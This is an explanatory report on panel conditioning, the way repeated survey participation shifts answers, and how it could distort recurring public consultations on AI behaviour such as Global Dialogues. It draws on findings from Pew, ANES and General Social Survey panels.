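# Panel conditioning when the same people are consulted repeatedly on AI norms

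## What panel conditioning is and which AI consultations are open to it

Panel conditioning is the change that taking part in one survey produces in a person's answers to later ones, or in the attitudes behind those answers. Some survey researchers call it time-in-sample bias. *Longitudinal Surveys* (Hillygus and Snell, 2015) traces the concern to Paul Lazarsfeld, a pioneer of the election panel, who in 1940 said the big unsolved problem of his method was that the interviews themselves might change opinions. In the last few years, AI developers and non-profit institutes have started asking the public at intervals how AI systems should behave. These consultations are open to panel conditioning when a round includes people who took part in an earlier one.

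Suppose an institute asks 1,000 people in January whether they agree that "an AI system should decline to give its own opinion on a contested moral question", and 50% agree. In March it asks 1,000 people the same question, and 55% agree. Half of the March participants had also taken part in January. Being asked then led them to keep thinking about the question, and 60% of them now agree. The 500 newcomers split evenly, as people did in January, so the overall figure is 55% even though nobody outside the consultation has changed their mind. If the institute overlooked this, it would naturally report that the public has grown warier of AI systems that moralise, and a developer might adjust its model to suit.

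Each consultation by the institute is a *round* (survey researchers say "wave"). People who had been consulted before are *returning participants*, and newcomers are *fresh participants*. *True change* is the change that would have occurred in the population between rounds if nobody had been consulted, which in this example is zero. The *conditioning effect* is the returning participants' actual average minus the average they would have given if nobody had asked them before. Here it is ten points, if those 500 people would otherwise have split evenly like everyone else.

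That proviso matters because nobody can observe what the returning participants would have answered. *Attrition*, the loss of participants who do not come back, can produce the same figures without any conditioning. Suppose that people who agreed in January were more likely to return, so that 60% of the returning 500 had agreed the first time, and that none of the 500 has changed their answer since. The March result is again 55%. Losses on this scale are common. Hillygus and Snell report that a monthly panel that the American National Election Study ran in 2008–2009 lost 36% of its participants in less than a year, and that people who care about a survey's topic tend to stay.

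### Ways of asking the public twice

A consultation's exposure to panel conditioning depends on whom the organiser invites. In a *repeated cross-section*, every round uses a newly drawn sample, as the typical tracking poll does during an election campaign. Hardly anyone answers twice, so conditioning has little effect. However, the organiser sees only totals. If 50% agree with the invented question in January and 50% in March, a hundred people may have switched sides in each direction without changing the totals.

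A *panel* asks the same people the questions each time, so it shows whose answers changed. Hillygus and Snell note that election polls typically find about 5% of voters undecided at any point in a campaign, but panels show that these are not always the same people. Panels also leave the most room for conditioning, because after the first round every participant has taken part before.

Two designs mix old and new participants. A *refreshment sample* is a group of new participants drawn from the same population and added at a later round. They answer the same questionnaire at the same time as everyone else. In a *rotating panel*, people join in batches called *entry groups*. Each group stays for a fixed number of rounds before another replaces it, so each round includes people who joined at different times. A participant's *time in panel* is the number of rounds they have been in, including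 the current one.

In market research, "panel" also means a pool of prescreened people who have said they are willing to take online surveys, usually for money. A researcher can draw a new sample from such a pool each round and call the result a repeated cross-section. But if nothing stops last round's participants from signing up again, the series contains an unplanned panel of unknown size. This is the main case to watch for in recurring AI consultations.

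There is also pressure to consult often. OpenAI reported in an update on its grant programme for democratic inputs to AI that many of the funded teams had seen public opinion change frequently, even from day to day. It suggested that a consultation might have to recur often enough to catch meaningful changes. When more rounds draw on one pool, the same people are more likely to take part again.

### A changed view or a changed report

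Hillygus and Snell distinguish two effects that are both called conditioning. In the first, participation changes what the person thinks, knows or does. In the second, which they call conditioned reporting, the person's view stays the same, but they answer differently because they have learned how the survey works.

The two could look like this on the invented question. After answering in January, one participant starts to notice when a chatbot offers its opinion on euthanasia. By March she has decided that it shouldn't, and she would tell a friend the same. Another participant has no settled view in either month, but he remembers that "disagree" opened a box asking for his reasons, so in March he ticks "agree" to finish sooner. Both participants add one to the March total for "agree".

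The difference matters to anyone who acts on the total. The man's answer is a measurement error, and a developer can't learn from it what he wants from an AI system. The woman's answer is sincere. An organiser could fairly call it the better answer, since many consultations exist to collect considered judgments rather than first reactions. But a trend line from January to March would still compare first reactions with considered judgments, which the wider public has had no occasion to form. According to Hillygus and Snell, studies that could tell the two kinds of answer apart are rare, so most organisers can't say which kind they have.

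### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit research organisation, runs a recurring consultation called Global Dialogues. It began with a pilot in which 1,200 people in 68 countries answered forty questions. CIP's review of the year, *2024*, then described the consultation as monthly, but the rounds settled at one every two months, with six in 2025.

Prolific, a company that supplies research participants online, does the recruiting. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), written for Prolific, describes the procedure. Staff group countries into regions and divide the 1,000 places among them in proportion to population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, gets 8.5% of the sample. Prolific stratifies further by sex and country where it has many members, but where members are scarce, anyone in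 the region can take a place, first come, first served. Staff monitor the quotas, advertise again for groups that lag, and message people directly if necessary.

The participants then move to Remesh, a platform for large written conversations. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that participants on Remesh write a statement in reply to a prompt, then vote on whether they agree with other people's statements and choose between pairs of them. A session typically has about ten such prompts. Someone who returns to Global Dialogues has therefore read and judged strangers' opinions about AI as well as given their own. They will also see some of the same questions again, because CIP planned a core set for every round to track change, according to the programme page, Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*.

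The Global Dialogues programme page, the yearly reviews by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), Banks's account, and *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026), the paper that examines the samples most closely, give no rule on whether a person may take part twice. None of these documents identifies returning participants or gives separate results for them, and neither does the web summary of CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Hadfield and Konya call Global Dialogues a "longitudinal survey", a term that Hillygus and Snell reserve for designs that interview the same people more than once. But Hadfield and Konya also describe recruiting about 1,000 participants for each round, which would fit a repeated cross-section.

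The published totals also don't show whether anyone took part more than once. Hadfield and Konya list seven rounds of between 971 and 1,280 participants, which add up to 7,522. CIP counts "more than 6,000 people" over seven rounds in the *Index*, and over 10,000 participants in six dialogues in its review of 2025. The gap between 7,522 and 6,000 is not evidence that CIP counted returning participants only once, because 7,522 is also "more than 6,000", and the sum without the first round is 6,242. Even proof that people returned would not show that returning had changed their answers.

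If participants can return, they may do so more often in some regions than in others. A region with few Prolific members has to fill its places from a small pool every two months, so the same people would return sooner there. Conditioning could then appear as a difference between regions as well as a change over time. This is conjecture until CIP or Prolific publishes how many participants return, which they could presumably work out from the platform's participant records.

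Sampling error is a separate problem, and a large one at this scale. Hadfield and Konya calculate that after weighting to the world's population by country, gender and age, a round of about 1,000 participants has an effective sample size of about 189. At that size, an even split has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, and the difference between two such rounds has a margin of about ten. A rise from 50% to 55% on the invented question would be unremarkable even if every participant were new. A bigger sample reduces sampling error but not the effect of conditioning, which shifts the result by the same amount as long as the share of returning participants stays the same.

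The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) intends to bring participants back deliberately, which makes panel conditioning a less hypothetical concern. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, lists "longitudinal panels" among the plans for 2026, together with an annual index of public trust and expectations. CIP has also told a reader of its blog that it is preparing longitudinal findings on trust across all the dialogues. Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that the organisation treats participants' answers as ground truth for evaluating AI models, so a spurious shift in the answers could change the standard that a model has to meet.

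### OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Pew

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how it wants its models to behave, and in August 2025 it released what it called a first iteration of public input on the Spec. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) covers about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English. Each person worked through 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, rather than reviewing the Spec itself. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate responses, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good response. The invented question would appear as a prompt about, say, abortion, with one of the four responses declining to take a side. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, found that participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and made some changes to the Spec where they disagreed.

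OpenAI's report does not name a recruitment platform or divide the results by earlier participation. OpenAI also does not say in it whether these people may join a second iteration, or how they relate to the pilot studies with around 1,000 individuals that it mentioned when it released an earlier version of the Spec. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it was still investing in this kind of consultation. If it invites the same people again, they will already have practised arguing about model behaviour on up to 20 prompts.

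Anthropic worked with CIP on an earlier exercise. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method that begins with choosing a target population and collecting principles from it, and ends with training a model on the result and evaluating it. A single exercise has no returning participants, so panel conditioning doesn't arise. If a developer repeated the procedure and compared the two sets of principles, conditioning could affect the comparison only if the same people contributed to both sets.

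Meta has held Community Forums on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. These use deliberative polling, in which the same people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, and answer the questionnaire again. The organisers want answers to change, since they use the change to measure the effect of discussion. Some of the change could still come from having answered the first questionnaire, and a control group that answers twice without any discussion would show how much. Panel conditioning would affect a trend across forums only if people from one forum also took part in the next. Tech Policy Press reported that the same lab has since planned a dialogue across several companies on attitudes to AI agents, with thousands of participants from the US and India.

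The Pew Research Center puts questions about AI to its American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults who answer its surveys repeatedly, and it has tested that panel for conditioning. The organiser of a standing panel knows who has answered before and how often, which is a clear advantage over a loosely recruited series of consultations.

### Fresh participants from a survey platform

A participant who is new to a programme may still have answered many questions about AI. Researchers of every kind recruit on platforms such as Prolific, so someone who joins Global Dialogues for the first time may already have taken a dozen surveys on chatbots for other people. Hillygus and Snell raise this possibility for online panels in general, whose members may be conditioned before a study's first round begins. They point out that members of two such panels, those of YouGov and GfK, commonly know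 more about politics than the general population. But knowledgeable people may just be more willing to join, and the observation doesn't necessarily apply to Prolific or to AI. In OpenAI's grant programme, the people some teams recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, but nothing in that finding suggests that surveys had made them so. The Global Dialogues documents contain no count of the AI surveys that participants had taken elsewhere.

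Experience of this kind would distort a consultation in two ways. First, comparing returning participants with fresh ones would understate the effect of conditioning. Suppose that in March 60% of returning participants agree with the invented question, and 53% of fresh participants do, because other AI surveys have already moved some of them up from 50%. The comparison gives an effect of seven points, although the returning participants stand ten points above people who have never been surveyed on the subject. Second, if AI becomes a more popular topic among researchers each year, each new sample from the platform will have more experience of AI surveys than the last. The results of a repeated cross-section could then drift, even with no returning participants, while public opinion outside the platform stays the same.

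## How answering once changes later answers

An earlier survey, whoever ran it, can affect a later answer only by changing how the person arrives at that answer. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) starts from a widely used model of answering published by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski in 2000. In this model, a person works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement, and reports an answer.

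Someone who first reads the invented statement in January has to decide what "decline to give its own opinion" covers, such as whether a chatbot has declined if it sets out both sides of the euthanasia debate. She then searches her memory and perhaps finds one odd exchange with a chatbot about eating meat. She forms a judgement from that and ticks a box, provided she doesn't mind the institute knowing. In March she understands the statement straight away and has more to recall, including her January answer. She may already have a judgement and not need to form one. When she reports it, she knows which answers lead to extra questions and that nothing bad happened after the last survey.

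### Learning and reflection

People who can't answer a question may look up the topic afterwards or ask someone who knows. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) proposes this mechanism for factual questions, where more people should give the right answer next time and fewer should say "don't know". With an opinion question, how answers change depends on what people find. If many participants read the same article about a chatbot that lectured a widow on euthanasia, more of them would probably agree that AI systems should keep their views to themselves, and their answers on a five-point scale would bunch together. If they asked friends who disagree with one another, the answers could spread out. On Remesh, some of this learning happens during the session, as participants read other people's statements.

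Answering a question can change later answers by prompting reflection, even without new information. *Attitudes over time* (Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith, 2009) is the source of what survey researchers call the cognitive stimulus account. In this account, a person who has no opinion on the subject of a question makes one up on the spot. Afterwards she keeps thinking about the subject, raises it with her family, and pays more attention when it is in the news. By the next round she has a settled view, which she reports.

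The cognitive stimulus account assumes that people make up at least some survey answers as they go, which is disputed. In *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) contrast theories of this kind with others in which people hold real opinions and either keep them or revise them when they learn something new. But the account requires only that some participants had no opinion when the first round began, and a consultation on how chatbots should behave very likely includes such people.

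Pennay and colleagues draw three predictions from it. Answers to questions about the same underlying attitude should become more consistent with each other, each person's answers should change less from round to round, and "don't know" should become rarer. None of these predictions is about the average. If the made-up answers in January erred equally in both directions, the average stays the same while each person's answers become more stable. The ten-point rise in the invented example therefore needs an extra assumption, that thinking about the statement moves more people towards agreement than away from it.

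It is also unclear whether repeated consultation should narrow or widen the spread of answers. Random answers scatter across the scale, so the spread should narrow as people replace them with settled ones. But a person who leans slightly one way in January may have persuaded herself to "strongly agree" by March, which would widen the spread.

*Panel conditioning and scale reliability* (2004), a conference paper that was a forerunner of *Attitudes over time*, tests part of this on the British Household Panel Study. Answers to the study's political questions became more consistent with one another between the first and second times the questions were asked, but not after that. Most of the gain came from the people least engaged in politics. This fits the idea that the first interview prompts people without settled views to form some, but doesn't prove it. Pennay and colleagues' own test, on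 an Australian panel, gave mixed results.

Pennay and colleagues also suggest that people reflect more if they know someone will ask them again. If so, an institute that tells its January participants about the March round is encouraging the effect.

### Pressure to be consistent

People may also want their answers to be consistent. A participant can match her March answer to her January one or make her answers to related questions agree, and the two have different consequences.

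To repeat an earlier answer on purpose, a person has to remember it. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) asked 3,809 members of a German panel to recall how they had answered two questions about the environment four months before, each on an eleven-point scale. People said they remembered in 31% of cases, and 34% of those recollections were exactly right. When people said they didn't remember and gave a best guess, 27% were still right, through luck or because their views hadn't changed. Rettig and Struminskaya treat the difference of seven percentage points as a rough measure of memory. Since it applies to less than a third of cases, memory would explain only about 2% of all answers.

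Memory matters more over shorter gaps. Rettig and Struminskaya cite a study by van Meurs and Saris in which about 70% of people repeated an answer correctly after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks, although these figures again include people who guessed well or hadn't changed their minds. Rounds of Global Dialogues are two months apart, compared with four months in the German panel, so memory could be a larger problem there. However, Rettig and Struminskaya measured what people can recall when asked, so their experiment doesn't show how many would repeat a remembered answer instead of giving their current opinion.

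Pennay and colleagues call it "freezing" when people repeat an old answer instead of updating it, which can hide a real change. Suppose that between January and March a scandal over a chatbot's moral advice raises agreement with the invented statement from 50% to 60% among people whom nobody has consulted. The 500 returning participants would have shifted by the same amount, but half of them repeat their January answers, which were evenly split. The other half agree at 60%, so agreement across the returning group is 55%. The true change is ten percentage points, and the conditioning effect is minus five. An institute that used only returning participants would report half of the real change and might take the steady answers as a sign of good data.

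The pressure to match answers on related questions is called the Socratic effect, after Socrates, who is supposed to have led people to correct themselves by asking questions. The psychologist William McGuire reported in 1960 that people's answers about logically connected beliefs became more consistent when he asked again later, although nobody had argued with them in between. Something similar can happen within one interview. In *Response order, party choice, and evaluations of the national economy*, Sturgis, Choo and Smith (2009) varied the order of two questions and found evidence that people tacitly bring their view of the economy into line with the party they vote for.

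This kind of consistency can create apparent change. Suppose that in January 80 of the 500 agreed that "an AI system should not try to influence users' moral views" but disagreed that it should decline to give its own. Answering both questions made them notice the tension. By March, 50 of them agree that it should decline, and the other 30 no longer object to influence. Agreement with the first statement falls by six points, and agreement with the second rises by ten, from 50% to 60%. Reflection produced the same figures in the original example.

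Jagodzinski, Kühnel and Schmidt (1987) looked for the effect in an ordinary panel, using four questions about attitudes to foreign "guest workers" in West Germany. *Is there a “Socratic Effect” in Nonexperimental Panel Studies?* distinguishes consistency in people's attitudes from consistency in how they answer. A person whose attitudes have become more coherent will give more coherent answers, but so will someone who has noticed that the four questions belong together and answers them alike. The results largely supported the central hypotheses, but two statistical models fitted the data equally well, so a good fit can't by itself show which process was at work. More than thirty years later, Schmidt joined Gloris, Grote and other colleagues in *Panel Conditioning or SOCRATIC EFFECT REVISITED* to examine whether citations of the 1987 paper had brought any theoretical progress.

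### Trust, approval and fatigue

One of Halpern-Manners's hypotheses is that people answer more completely and frankly as they come to trust the organiser. Suppose the institute also asks participants whether they have ever consulted a chatbot about their marriage. Some who have will deny it in January because they don't know who will see the answer. By March, taking part has caused them no embarrassment, and a few now say yes. On sensitive questions, the average should then move towards the less respectable answer, and fewer people should refuse or say "don't know". Trust should make little difference on questions that embarrass nobody.

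The evidence for greater frankness is poor. Pennay and colleagues list two earlier studies that support it, two that found no such effect, and two that found the opposite. Halpern-Manners suggests that the opposite might happen because a question can make someone aware that her peers don't approve of her view or conduct. She may then change it, or just give a safer answer next time. Pennay and colleagues add that panel members may come to feel that they belong to the panel, which could make them keener to give a good impression. That seems a real possibility in AI consultations that encourage participants to think of themselves as helping to design a model.

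Fatigue affects every step. In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) study the shortcuts people take to save effort, such as picking the first option, agreeing with any statement, or choosing "don't know". They point out that repetition could lead people to take more shortcuts because they are bored, or fewer because familiar questions are easier to answer. They also distinguish learning how surveys work in general from learning the content of particular questions. For instance, someone who has taken surveys on other topics may know that certain answers lead to follow-up questions before seeing any question about AI.

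To test this, the researchers randomly divided members of a commercial German online pool into two groups of about 880. One group received the same questions on social attitudes in all six rounds, and the other received them only in the sixth, after five rounds on other topics. The researchers varied the form of the questions to measure how common the three shortcuts were. People took shortcuts in every round, but the frequency didn't change as the rounds went on, whether these came monthly or every three months. The study may have underestimated the effect of repeated questioning, because between 36% and 47% of participants had dropped out by the last round, and the most tired may have been among them. The three measures also don't cover the shortcut in the earlier example, where a man ticks "agree" to avoid a box asking for reasons.

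### The predictions side by side

The table shows how each mechanism should affect returning participants' answers. Stability is how closely the same people's answers match from one round to the next. Pennay and colleagues state the direction of most of the effects listed for reflection. Many of the other directions are inferences from how the mechanism works and are less certain than a table makes them look.

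| Mechanism | Average | Spread on a scale | "Don't know" | Correlation between related items | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the topic | Moves towards what people found | Narrows if their sources agree, widens if they don't | Falls | Rises | Rises after the second round |
| Reflection | No set direction | Narrows as random answers disappear, widens if views harden | Falls | Rises | Rises after the second round |
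| Repeating a remembered answer | Stays near its earlier level, even if opinion moves | Stays near its earlier level | Stays near its earlier level | Little change | High from the second round on |
| Matching related answers (Socratic effect) | Moves on the items people revise | No set direction | No set direction | Rises | Rises after the second round |
| Trust in the organiser | Moves towards less approved answers on sensitive items | Widens if people had crowded around the approved answer | Falls | No set direction | Rises after the second round |
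| Shortcuts and fatigue | Moves towards the quickest answer | Narrows if people settle on the same option | Rises, unless it leads to more questions | Rises among items worded the same way | Rises with habit, falls with random ticking |

The spread column applies only to questions with a scale. On an agree/disagree question, the share who agree (*p*) determines the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), so the spread adds no information.

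Stability rises in nearly every row, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Four participants could tick "agree" in January, March and May for different reasons. The first has thought hard about chatbots and moral questions, the second remembers saying "agree" and doesn't want to seem fickle, the third always ticks the second box from the left, and the fourth had a firm opinion before joining the panel. Their answers would be identical in the data. If the institute reversed the order of the options in May, the third participant's answer would probably change, but the second would still tick "agree" because she remembers her earlier answer. Answering speed doesn't help much either. Careless people answer fast, but Rettig and Struminskaya suggest that a quick answer may also come from a judgement the person already has ready.

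Timing offers a better clue, but using it takes at least three rounds, because two rounds give an institute only one figure for stability and no way to tell whether it is rising. If people form or revise a view after the January round, their January and March answers will match poorly, but their March and May answers will match closely. If people repeat what they remember, their answers will match closely from the start.

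Correlations between related items can be equally ambiguous unless the institute words some statements in the opposite direction. Suppose the questionnaire also states that "an AI system should say what it thinks when a user asks about a moral dispute". People who have reflected should agree with either this statement or the one favouring reticence, but not both, which strengthens the negative correlation between the two. Tired people who agree with everything agree with both, which weakens it. If all the statements favour reticence, both groups raise the correlation.

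A fall in "don't know" answers is easy to misread as a change of opinion. Suppose that in January 200 of the returning 500 agreed, 200 disagreed and 100 didn't know. By March, all of the undecided have formed an opinion, 60 for and 40 against. Agreement has risen from 40% to 52% of the group, although nobody switched sides. If the institute reports only the people with an opinion, agreement rises from 50% to 52%. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, found that novices said "don't know" significantly more often than trained respondents, but found no systematic difference in the preferences the two groups expressed. An organiser can therefore see a clear conditioning effect in the share of "don't know" answers and none in the average opinion.

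### Which questions should be most open to the effect

Most of these mechanisms could affect answers to the invented statement. Few people have had to decide how reticent a chatbot should be, so participants can still learn about the question and reflect on it, especially if they talk to chatbots between rounds. They probably haven't compared their related opinions about influence or honesty before, and those opinions may conflict. Because the statement is abstract, a tired participant may simply agree and move on. Trust is the exception, because hardly anyone would be ashamed of either answer.

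Repeated questioning has fewer ways to change the answers of someone who has argued for twenty years about whether abortion should be legal. She has little to look up, and she long ago did any reflecting that might change her opinion. Her views on related matters already fit together, or she can explain why they don't. She may well remember her January answer, since Rettig and Struminskaya found that people recall extreme answers to attitude questions better than moderate ones, but this does no harm if she would have given the same answer anyway. Trust and fatigue can still affect her answers. If her opinion would shock her neighbours, she may admit to it only once she trusts the institute, and by the sixth round she may, like any respondent, be tired enough to tick the wrong box.

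This comparison suggests that learning, reflection and the Socratic effect should change answers most when the question is difficult and its subject is unfamiliar and rarely discussed. Struminskaya and Bosnjak note in *Panel Conditioning* that Lazarsfeld, writing about repeated interviews in 1940, already distinguished issues that concern the respondent from other issues. The prediction also fits the British result, in which consistency increased most among the least politically engaged people.

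This is still only a prediction, and none of these studies covered AI norms. Binswanger and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and found an effect on "don't know" answers but not on the preferences themselves. In an experiment with an internet panel, Halpern-Manners found the strongest effects for questions about past events that are hard to recall on the spot, but he analysed reports of deviant behaviour, which may not respond to repetition in the same way as opinions. Questions on familiar subjects may be just as prone to conditioning if they are sensitive or have tedious follow-ups, because repeated interviews can change how much respondents trust the survey and teach them which answers avoid the follow-ups.

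## What election and social panels have found

The closest evidence for AI consultations comes from long-running panels on politics and social attitudes. Most researchers who have checked these panels for conditioning found small effects or none. But in one careful comparison, returning and new participants differed by four to ten percentage points on a few opinion questions. The top of that range matches the effect in the invented example, so it matters which kinds of panel and question produce such gaps.

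### Turnout and election surveys

Election researchers have an advantage over people who study opinions, because official records show who voted. Aage Clausen in 1968, and Michael Traugott and John Katosh in 1979, checked the turnout of people in US election studies against those records. They raised the possibility that an interview before the election had prompted some people to vote who otherwise wouldn't have. However, people who agree to answer questions about politics are more likely to vote anyway, so high turnout among them could have either cause.

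Researchers can study panel conditioning by comparing members of a panel with people who will join it later. Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, did this for Pew's American Trends Panel, which has more than 13,000 members and sends them about two online surveys a month. They used commercial voter files to compare the voting histories of four groups, recruited in 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2018. They weighted the groups to make them as alike as possible in 2012, before any of them had joined. In the 2014 election, 68% of those who had joined that year voted, compared with 62% to 64% in the groups that had yet to join.

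The turnout gap of four to six points seen in 2014 did not reappear in 2016 or 2018, and Amaya and colleagues conclude that there is no compelling evidence of an effect on turnout after 2014. But Pew finished recruiting the last of the four groups in October 2018, so researchers could only compare old members with new ones in that November's election. The remaining evidence comes from the 2014 and 2016 elections, and only 2014 showed a gap.

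Joining the panel seems to have led some people to register as voters. Each time Pew compared the groups by when they joined, the newest recruits reported the lowest registration rate. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits said they were registered, compared with 79% of the 2015 and 2017 groups and 82% of the 2014 group. Only the difference between 76% and 82% was statistically significant. Pew's switch from telephone to postal recruitment in 2018 might explain part of that year's gap, but not the same pattern in earlier years, when all the groups had joined by telephone.

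Even among new recruits, the voter registration rate was well above the 67% that the Census Bureau found among adult citizens in 2018. Amaya and colleagues point out that the Census figure is somewhat too low, but differences between people who join panels and those who don't probably distorted the panel's estimate more than the effect of joining did.

In several American National Election Studies, researchers questioned returning participants and a fresh cross-section (a refreshment sample) in parallel. In *Panel Effects in the American National Election Studies*, Bartels (1999) ran typical statistical models on both groups and concluded that substantial biases were likely to be fairly rare, even when the groups had markedly different characteristics. Campaign interest and turnout were the exceptions.

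This finding is less reassuring for a consultation, because Bartels studied relationships between variables and a consultation usually reports averages. Suppose 40% of younger and 60% of older fresh participants agree with the invented statement about AI systems and moral questions, compared with 50% and 70% of returning participants. The gap between young and old is 20 points in both groups, so a model of how age affects opinion would look sound, but the overall level of agreement would be ten points too high. The comparison also measures attrition and conditioning together, since returning participants are those who chose to stay.

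*The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* (Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner, 2025) describes an Austrian panel that ran for 23 rounds, each with about 3,000 participants from a commercial pool of 154,000 volunteers. By the round after the 2024 election, some people had taken part in every round, while others had joined recently. The researchers tested whether the number of rounds a person had completed predicted seven measures of how they answered, including "don't know" answers, rushing, extreme opinions, and choosing the same option for every item in a grid. Several measures came from a set of immigration questions that had appeared in 18 of the 23 rounds.

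Only one of the seven was related to experience. With each extra round, people became 0.3 percentage points less likely to fail an attention check, a question that tells them which answer to tick. That comes to almost seven points between someone in their first round and someone in their 23rd.

The result is reassuring about fatigue, although the people who found the surveys most tiresome may have left before 2024. It provides little evidence about whether repeated questioning changes opinions, because all seven measures could have stayed much the same even if twenty rounds of questions had made participants slightly more hostile to immigration. Partheymüller and colleagues also had no independent fresh sample for comparison. New members of their panel may already have taken dozens of surveys elsewhere in the commercial pool, and Global Dialogues has the same problem with Prolific.

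### Pew's experiment with news questions

Pew's best evidence on panel conditioning comes from a randomized experiment. In November 2019, Pew surveyed the whole panel about news and media. It then randomly chose 1,000 panelists and asked them nothing more on the subject until August 2020. Pew calls this gap 11 months, though it is closer to nine. During that time, Pew invited the other 10,855 panelists to six more surveys about news and media. In August, both groups answered some of the November questions again, and so did new recruits who had never taken a survey on the panel.

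The frequently asked group reported less interest in the news than the rarely asked group, although Amaya and colleagues had expected that if the surveys changed people's behaviour, they would increase that interest. In the frequently asked group, 50% said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 57% of the rarely asked group, and there was a similar gap on following the news. The two existing groups did not differ significantly in how often they discussed politics, but 24% of the new recruits reported frequent discussion, compared with 18% of the rarely asked group.

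Party affiliation and voter registration did not differ significantly between the groups overall. Newly recruited women were less likely to identify with a major party than women in the rarely asked group, but one such result could easily be chance when five questions are each compared by age, education and gender.

Amaya and colleagues think the lower figures are probably more accurate, because people exaggerate at first to seem well informed and become more honest as they come to trust the organisation. The researchers accept that tired or hurried participants could produce the same figures, but they doubt that people were trying to shorten the survey, because answers on this panel rarely lead to extra questions. They also see no strong theoretical reason why belonging to a panel would make people follow the news less.

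The trust explanation doesn't fit the seven-point gap very well. Both groups already belonged to the panel in November 2019, and many members had taken dozens of surveys by then. Both had had the same time to learn that Pew was harmless, so if trust in Pew makes people more honest, it should have made both groups more honest. The groups differed in how often they had answered questions about news.

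A more likely explanation is that the questions changed how people judged themselves. Someone who has taken six surveys about the news may have noticed how many stories she missed, and may no longer say she follows current affairs most of the time. Her new answer might be more accurate. Or she might just have a stricter idea of what "most of the time" means, in which case her November and August answers aren't comparable.

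Trust more plausibly explains the answers about discussing politics. The two experienced groups gave similar answers and the newcomers differed from them, as one would expect if a few surveys are enough to put people at ease. But this evidence is weaker because Pew did not assign the newcomers at random. They had joined in a different year, and weighting may not have removed every difference between the groups.

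The comparison of entry groups is also inconclusive. In August 2020, 60% of the newest group said they followed government most of the time, compared with 55% of the 2014 recruits and 51% of those who joined in 2018 and 2019. If people became steadily more honest with experience, the 2014 recruits should have had the lowest figure. Of 35 such comparisons across the years, 29 were not statistically significant, and Amaya and colleagues suspect that the other six reflect differences between the groups that the weighting did not correct.

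Surveys often ask people whether they voted, and voter files show whether they did, so comparing the two would have been a better test of honesty. If experienced members are more candid, fewer of them should claim a vote they never cast. Amaya and colleagues used the files to see whether the panel changed members' behaviour, but they don't report this comparison.

The study's main conclusion is that conditioning "does not contribute significant error to panel estimates". That seems fair for party affiliation, where none of 20 comparisons between entry groups was significant. For following current affairs, it depends on what counts as significant error. According to the study, combining all the entry groups dilutes any effect, but about 92% of the existing members in this experiment were in the frequently asked group, so the rest could have diluted it only slightly.

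### Opinions in the General Social Survey

The General Social Survey, which the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, is a standard source on what Americans think about subjects from abortion to government spending. In 2006 it became a rotating panel, with up to three interviews per person at two-year intervals. Halpern-Manners used the change to compare 1,536 people interviewed for the second time in 2008 with 1,581 interviewed for the first time that year. To keep attrition from distorting the result, he included first-time respondents only if they also came back in 2010.

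He compared the groups on 297 items. At the 5% significance level, 35 items differed, compared with about 15 expected by chance. At the 1% level, 21 differed, compared with about three expected by chance. He then corrected for the number of tests, limiting the expected share of false positives among the findings to 10%. This left 18 items, of which about two would be expected to be false positives.

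These are some of the differences he reports, in per cent:

| Answer | Returning | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Current public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 53.5 | 43.6 |
| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1 | 60.8 |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 34.9 | 30.8 |
| Own standard of living is higher than parents' was | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2 | 7.9 |
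| Refused to report income | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Knew whether antibiotics kill viruses | 65.6 | 59.4 |

The item on premarital sex was borderline at the 10% threshold. The antibiotics question and three other science questions did not meet it, but returning participants did better on all four. That pattern is consistent with people looking things up or talking about them after an interview. The lower refusal rates are consistent with people coming to trust the survey.

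The changes in opinion are harder to explain. Returning participants were more tolerant of hateful speech but stricter about premarital sex, so one interview had not made them more liberal or more conservative overall. They were also more likely to choose the middle option on assistance for Black Americans. They may have thought about the issue and decided that the current level was right, or found the middle answer the least awkward to give an interviewer. Whatever the reason, the effects differed between questions, so an organiser could not apply a single correction from this study to a whole questionnaire.

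Halpern-Manners also checked whether the groups might have differed for some other reason. The 2008 survey contained 19 suitable questions that neither group had seen before. If the returning participants had been different kinds of people, they should have answered some of these differently too. After correction for multiple tests, the groups' answers did not differ on any of the 19. He also found no sign that the two groups had lost different kinds of people. The published version, *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017), likewise concludes that conditioning affects at least some items.

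Conditioning may also have affected the other 279 items. With around 1,500 people in each group, a difference between two percentages near 50 has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and many questions went to only part of the sample, so a conditioning effect of two or three points would usually have gone undetected. The effects in the table are probably overestimated, because they stand out among hundreds of comparisons partly because chance made them larger. A repeat of the study would likely find smaller gaps on the same questions.

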